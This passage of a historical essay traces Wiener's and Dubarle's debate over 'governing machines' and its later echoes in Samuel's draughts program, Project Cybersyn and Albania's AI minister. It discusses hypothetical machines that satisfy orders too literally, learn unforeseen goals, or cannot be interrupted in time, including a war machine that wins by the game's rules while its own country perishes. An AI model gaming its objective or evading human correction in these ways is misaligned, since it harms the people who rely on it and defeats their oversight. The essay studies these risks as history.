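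Wiener then turns to Greek tragedy and fairy tales, which he thinks taught people to distrust unlimited power. Prometheus brought fire to mankind and suffered for it. A man with this tragic sense, he writes, will approach the splitting of the atom "with fear and trembling", and will not hand the choice between good and evil to a machine without still accepting full responsibility for it.

### The monkey's paw and the djinnee

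Wiener uses two stories to distinguish machines that cannot learn from machines that can. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father uses a magic paw to wish for a sum of money. A representative of his son's employer then arrives with exactly that sum, as compensation for the son's death at work. (Wiener gives the sum as a hundred pounds, but it is two hundred in Jacobs's story.) The other story, from the *Thousand and One Nights*, is about a fisherman who breaks the seal on a bottle and lets out an angry djinnee.

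A decision machine that cannot learn is "completely literal-minded", like the monkey's paw. If a government ordered such a machine to bring unemployment below 3 per cent, conscripting everyone out of work would satisfy the order. Wiener advises us never to let such a machine decide our conduct until we have examined the laws by which it acts and know that we can accept its principles. This is demanding but possible, because the rules stay as the designer wrote them.

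Wiener compared a machine that can learn to the djinnee. It "will in no way be obliged" to make the decisions that we would have made, or that we would accept. Inspecting the machine on the first day is less useful, because experience will change how it decides. For example, it might learn from past records that unemployment falls fastest when labour offices turn applicants away, although nobody wrote such a rule.

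Wiener had explained the mechanism a few pages earlier, in his discussion of chess. A designer can make a feature of a machine's behaviour a constraint, which learning cannot alter, or a preference, which makes some behaviour more likely but allows other kinds. If the rules of chess are constraints, a learning machine can improve its tactics and will still be playing chess, but if they are only preferences, it may turn "without notice" into one that does a totally different task. He also said that badly chosen opponents might ruin a good learning machine, just as the wrong riders ruin a horse.

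Constraints would therefore offer some protection against the djinnee, though Wiener does not return to them when he discusses government. They would probably work less well there, because chess has a short and complete list of rules, while nobody can list everything a government must not do. A carelessly worded constraint also brings back the problem of the monkey's paw.

Wiener began his reply by dismissing the fear that a machine might take control, which fits awkwardly with his description here of machines whose decisions may be unacceptable to the people who rely on them. He can hold both views because people give his djinnee its authority, and he blames them for doing so. He warns that anyone who throws his responsibility on the machine, whether or not it can learn, will find that responsibility "coming back seated on the whirlwind". But someone who has handed over a decision and cannot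 easily take it back may not care much whether the machine took control or was given it. Wiener did not discuss that case in 1954, though he returned to learning machines in 1960 and 1964.

Wiener ends by arguing that when people in an organisation work as "cogs and levers and rods" instead of as responsible human beings, it matters little that they are flesh and blood. Government bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations can all be machines in this sense. They can carry out an order as literally as the monkey's paw, and they will not give the right answers to people who ask the wrong questions.

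### How far the two men disagreed

Wiener shared Dubarle's fear that a few people would use superior information to manage everyone else. At the start of his reply, Wiener rejects a different fear, that a machine would seize power for itself. Dubarle had not feared this, so Wiener was perhaps answering the readers he expected.

They differed more over where the danger lay. Dubarle wrote about a State, or a single world government, that might one day own the necessary equipment. Wiener thought the danger was already present in both Cold War blocs and in private corporations.

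Wiener also did not answer the hardest case in the review, a State that achieves its aims without force and whose people may on average be happy. His warnings about war, propaganda and machines that follow instructions too literally mostly concern governments that do visible harm. Apart from the idea of "know-what", he says little about what would be wrong with a governing machine that works and that most people like.

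Triclot lists Dubarle among the members of a French society for the study of cybernetics, founded in 1950 with Wiener as one of its patrons. In September of that year Dubarle returned to the *machine à gouverner* in the review *Esprit*, in a much calmer tone. He wrote that the means for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was still time to think about it. Wiener ended his reply in the 1954 text with the warning that "the hour is very late".

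## What the record after 1950 shows

### What Dubarle and Wiener wrote later

In September 1950, *Esprit* published Dubarle's calmer article alongside a much angrier editorial on "the age of robots" by its new editor, Albert Béguin, which opened the issue's pages on cybernetics. Béguin warned of an inhuman, Kafkaesque city whose inhabitants' only joy would be seeing everything work properly, and he attacked technocrats who recognised no law but efficiency and statistics. Triclot, who quotes both articles, thinks Béguin took his alarm from Dubarle's own 1948 review.

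Dubarle, by contrast, complained that various books and articles had led educated readers to expect that human affairs would at last be governed rationally. His own review had been one of them. He now left politics to Béguin and wrote about how far mathematics could deal with human behaviour. He had once advised the technicians to recruit a philosopher, and in the early 1960s he more or less took on that role himself. He sat on the terminology committee of the French society for operational research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations, and attended a seminar on the mathematics of politics and strategy.

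Dubarle's change of tone is weak evidence against his 1948 warning. Even then, he said the governing machine was not for the near future, and nothing Triclot quotes from 1950 suggests he had come to think a working one would be harmless.

Wiener moved in the opposite direction. In a 1952 paper he still thought machines far less complex than people, and dangerous only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". The quotation comes from *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), Arthur Samuel's short commentary on that paper. Samuel was the IBM engineer whose draughts-playing program did much to change Wiener's mind.

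The program scored each possible move by multiplying advantages, such as extra pieces and freedom to move, by weights and adding the results. From time to time it stopped playing and searched the record of past games for the weights that best matched the wins. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener gives 10:3:2 and 9:4:4 as possible weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. Suppose one move improves command by one unit, and another improves mobility by one and pieces by two. With the first set of weights the moves score 10 and 7, so the machine plays the first move. With the second set they score 9 and 12, so it plays the other. Nobody programmed that choice, but anyone can work out afterwards why the machine made it.

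After ten to twenty hours of play and training, the program could beat the man who had written it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used this to attack the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He accepted that people might in principle understand everything such a machine did, but he worried that they would understand it too late because the machine worked so much faster than they did.

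This argument applied the idea of feedback to the operator. To correct a machine, a person needs a way to stop it and information about when to do so. Wiener compared an operator without this information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand because he gets no signals about the position of his legs. A factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

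Wiener also changed his mind about Samuel Butler. In 1954 he had advised readers not to take *Erewhon* too seriously. In 1960 he criticised people who dismissed Butler's prediction, and wrote that as machines became more capable, the catastrophe of their dominance "comes nearer and nearer". He based this on a comparison with slavery, in which a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interviewer for U.S. News & World Report asked him whether computers might some day get the upper hand. He answered that there was "definitely" such a danger if people did not take a realistic attitude, and called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

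By 1960 Wiener had given up the reassurance that machines were "far too crude" to dominate anyone, but he still blamed people for the danger. He had feared literal obedience since at least 1949, when he wrote in an essay for the *New York Times* that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask". The paper never printed the essay, but Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes it. In 1960 he combined this fear with the problem of speed, arguing that if we cannot interrupt a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire".

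In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener came closer to answering Dubarle than he had in 1950. He argued that a learning machine can take over any task that has a clear and objective test of success, such as chess. The croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland* has no such test because the Queen keeps changing the rules, so nobody can learn a successful policy for it. Wiener thought the economy was uncomfortably similar to this game, with important changes to the rules every ten years or so. Even the first skyscraper built of aluminium would alter the demand for steel. This is Dubarle's problem of stable prediction, which Wiener had quoted in 1950 but hardly discussed.

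If Wiener was right, a learning machine would be poorly suited to governing a whole society, but more dangerous in a narrower task for which officials could write a test of success and get it wrong. His example was nuclear war. Nobody had experience of a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so a machine would have to learn from war games, and it would aim to win by the game's rules even if its own country perished. Wiener suspected that the United States and Russia were considering the idea, though he offered no evidence.

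He also suggested that officials might want such a machine because people who face a terrible decision like to put the responsibility elsewhere, for instance on a device they do not fully understand but that has "a presumed objectivity". He compared this to the blank cartridges that let each member of a firing squad believe he may not have killed anyone. Wiener wanted people to check a machine's work at every stage, as an expert translator might correct a translating machine sentence by sentence. He had little faith in "failsafe" devices, because engineers can build them only against dangers that somebody has already recognised.

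Samuel answered the 1960 article in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules.

Samuel was right about where the program's behaviour came from, but Wiener's argument required only that the programmer had not foreseen the machine's subsidiary intentions, not that the machine had a will. Samuel's own program was a good example, since, as Wiener pointed out, Samuel could hardly have lost to it if he had foreseen all its habits. The example has limits, because Samuel was no expert at draughts and started winning again after a little more instruction, and because losing a board game does no harm.

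In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1981 he judged Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified", but explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he expected computers to remain far inferior to the brain. By 1981, manufacturers were promising a million circuit elements on a square centimetre. Samuel, Wiener's most determined critic, thus confirmed that the early reassurance depended on the equipment of the time.

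### How later readers understood the governing machine

Readers of Wiener have drawn different warnings from him, depending on which text they cite. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes the 1950 passage on machines "helpless by themselves" as a warning about manipulation by the machines' owners. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of the risks of AI, cites the 1960 article on how hard it is to give a machine a purpose that matches what people actually prefer.

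French discussion stayed closer to administration. Triclot argues that Dubarle's fiction not only expressed a fear of computers but also helped define the computer in France as a tool for managing organisations. His main evidence is Couffignal's description of his own machine. Couffignal wrote that arranging its parts was above all a problem in the scientific organisation of work. He hoped to do without an electronic memory by recording intermediate results on a tape in the order the machine would use them.

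Couffignal published these ideas in February 1948, ten months before Dubarle's review, so he cannot have taken them from it. The dates do support a more modest claim, which Triclot also makes, that Dubarle enlarged an existing French idea of the computer until it covered the whole State. There is less evidence that the fiction then influenced real machines. Couffignal's project ended in 1952, and Triclot finds that by September 1950 French writers on computing had stopped treating the governing machine as their goal.

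Historians also disagree about how frightened Dubarle was. Triclot calls the review a radical dystopia. Moatti (2017), in *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, finds it less alarmist than a 2014 newspaper article in which the philosopher Cynthia Fleury attacked the use of probability as the only basis for decisions. The review supports both readings, because Dubarle admired the machines for two thirds of it and described a world "worse than hell" near the end.

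In October 1980 *Le Monde* returned to the subject with an article by Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the national school of administration, headlined "Des machines à gouverner ?" ("Governing machines?"). Kalfon wrote that France had 120,000 automated files and that the average French person appeared in 200 of them. If the State linked them, it could assemble an ideal portrait of each citizen and press him to resemble it. Computers could also deduce facts a person had never given, such as how the face in an identity photograph would look in twenty-five years.

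Kalfon's conclusion is close to Wiener's of 1950. He wrote that governing machines make the people who hold them more efficient but no wiser, and that people who hide behind a machine's decisions are giving up their freedom. He did not share Wiener's later worry, because he thought computers could not invent. The files he described differ from the machine in Dubarle's review, which was to forecast society from averages. A tax office can look up one man's income without a theory of how millions of people will react, so this kind of control avoids the problem of stable prediction.

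Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted both articles in October 2021 and linked them to the codes that people then had to show on their phones to enter public places. The group sees a single path from 1948 through 1980 to the pandemic. The codes let a machine grant or refuse access, but the machine applied a rule that politicians had made and did not forecast anything or choose a policy.

### Project Cybersyn in Chile

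Chile came closer to Dubarle's idea under Salvador Allende, the socialist president elected in 1970. His government was nationalising companies faster than it could learn to manage them. In July 1971 a young official, Fernando Flores, wrote to ask Stafford Beer, a British specialist in management cybernetics, for help. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Miller Medina, 2006) describes the resulting Project Cybersyn as a set of models of the nationalised factories and a network that carried economic data quickly between the factories and the government.

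According to Americas Quarterly, the team found 500 unused telex machines in an old warehouse and distributed them to factories within four months. The factories used these machines, which send typed messages over a wire, to report figures such as production, energy use and absenteeism. Staff in Santiago fed the figures into a single mainframe computer.

The software checked whether each figure lay within its normal range. If a cement works usually made between 90 and 110 tonnes a day and reported 70, the system sent a warning to the manager responsible. The warning went to the level above only if he failed to solve the problem within a fixed time. The computer detected problems, and people decided what to do. This is much closer to a thermostat than to Dubarle's machine, which was to compare the possible measures and pick the best. According to Americas Quarterly, Allende's one condition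 was that the project increase workers' participation.

The hardest test came in October 1972, when truck owners opposed to Allende went on strike across the country. The government set up a crisis centre, which received about 2,000 telex messages a day and used them to direct some 200 trucks whose drivers had stayed loyal. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Cybernetics for the People*, Medina said the strike could have brought down the government much earlier than the coup did. She said the network was most valuable during the strike.

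*Project Cybersyn*, a critical note on Medina's research, accepts that the telex network helped but does not credit cybernetics for this. The crisis centre seems to have used neither the project's forecasting software nor its control room. Telex's main advantage over the telephone was that it left a written record, and telegrams would have worked just as well.

*Networked Information and Industrial Output* tries to measure the telex network's effect with monthly figures for twenty industrial sectors. The strike cut total output by roughly 9 per cent. An economic model estimated how much the shortage of trucks should have reduced each sector's output, and the four sectors to which the government gave priority exceeded their estimates by 17 index points on average. To test whether chance could explain the difference between these sectors and the rest, the study shuffled the priority labels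 among the sectors. About one shuffle in ten produced a difference at least as large, which, with so few sectors, is weak evidence against chance. The gains were also concentrated in sectors with state ownership, simple supply chains and military help with distribution, so the telex network may explain only part of them.

The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, three days after he ordered the control room moved to the presidential palace. Medina (2011), in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, writes that the system "was never completely implemented". It covered nationalised industry rather than the whole of politics, left decisions to people, and ran for less than two years. The Chilean case therefore provides little evidence about whether Dubarle's forecasts could have stayed valid.

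The coup exposes a gap in Dubarle's argument. He expected the State to win without violence, and he did not consider opponents who would abandon the political game and attack with the air force. A government with such a machine would need the army's loyalty before it could benefit from its superior information.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's online services website. Rama promised that it would make public tenders free of corruption. A presidential decree, however, made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

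Diella's task was much more modest than its title. Choosing among bids for a road is the kind of work Wiener thought a machine might do, because officials can state the test of success in advance, such as the lowest price for a given quality. But whoever writes the test can still favour a friend by requiring a feature that only the friend's company offers, and companies that learn how the system scores bids will write theirs to suit it. The appointment shows that a government was willing to give a machine a formal place in its decisions, but not how much the machine decided or whether it decided well.

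Awarding public contracts is both an office task and a part of government. Dubarle's argument had also moved from office work to the State, starting with a machine that ran a postal cheque office and going on to larger tasks. Wiener wanted a safeguard even for a much smaller job. In 1964 he wrote that he would hate to ride in the first automatic car unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree. In procurement, the equivalent would be an official who can check an award and cancel it before the State signs the contract.
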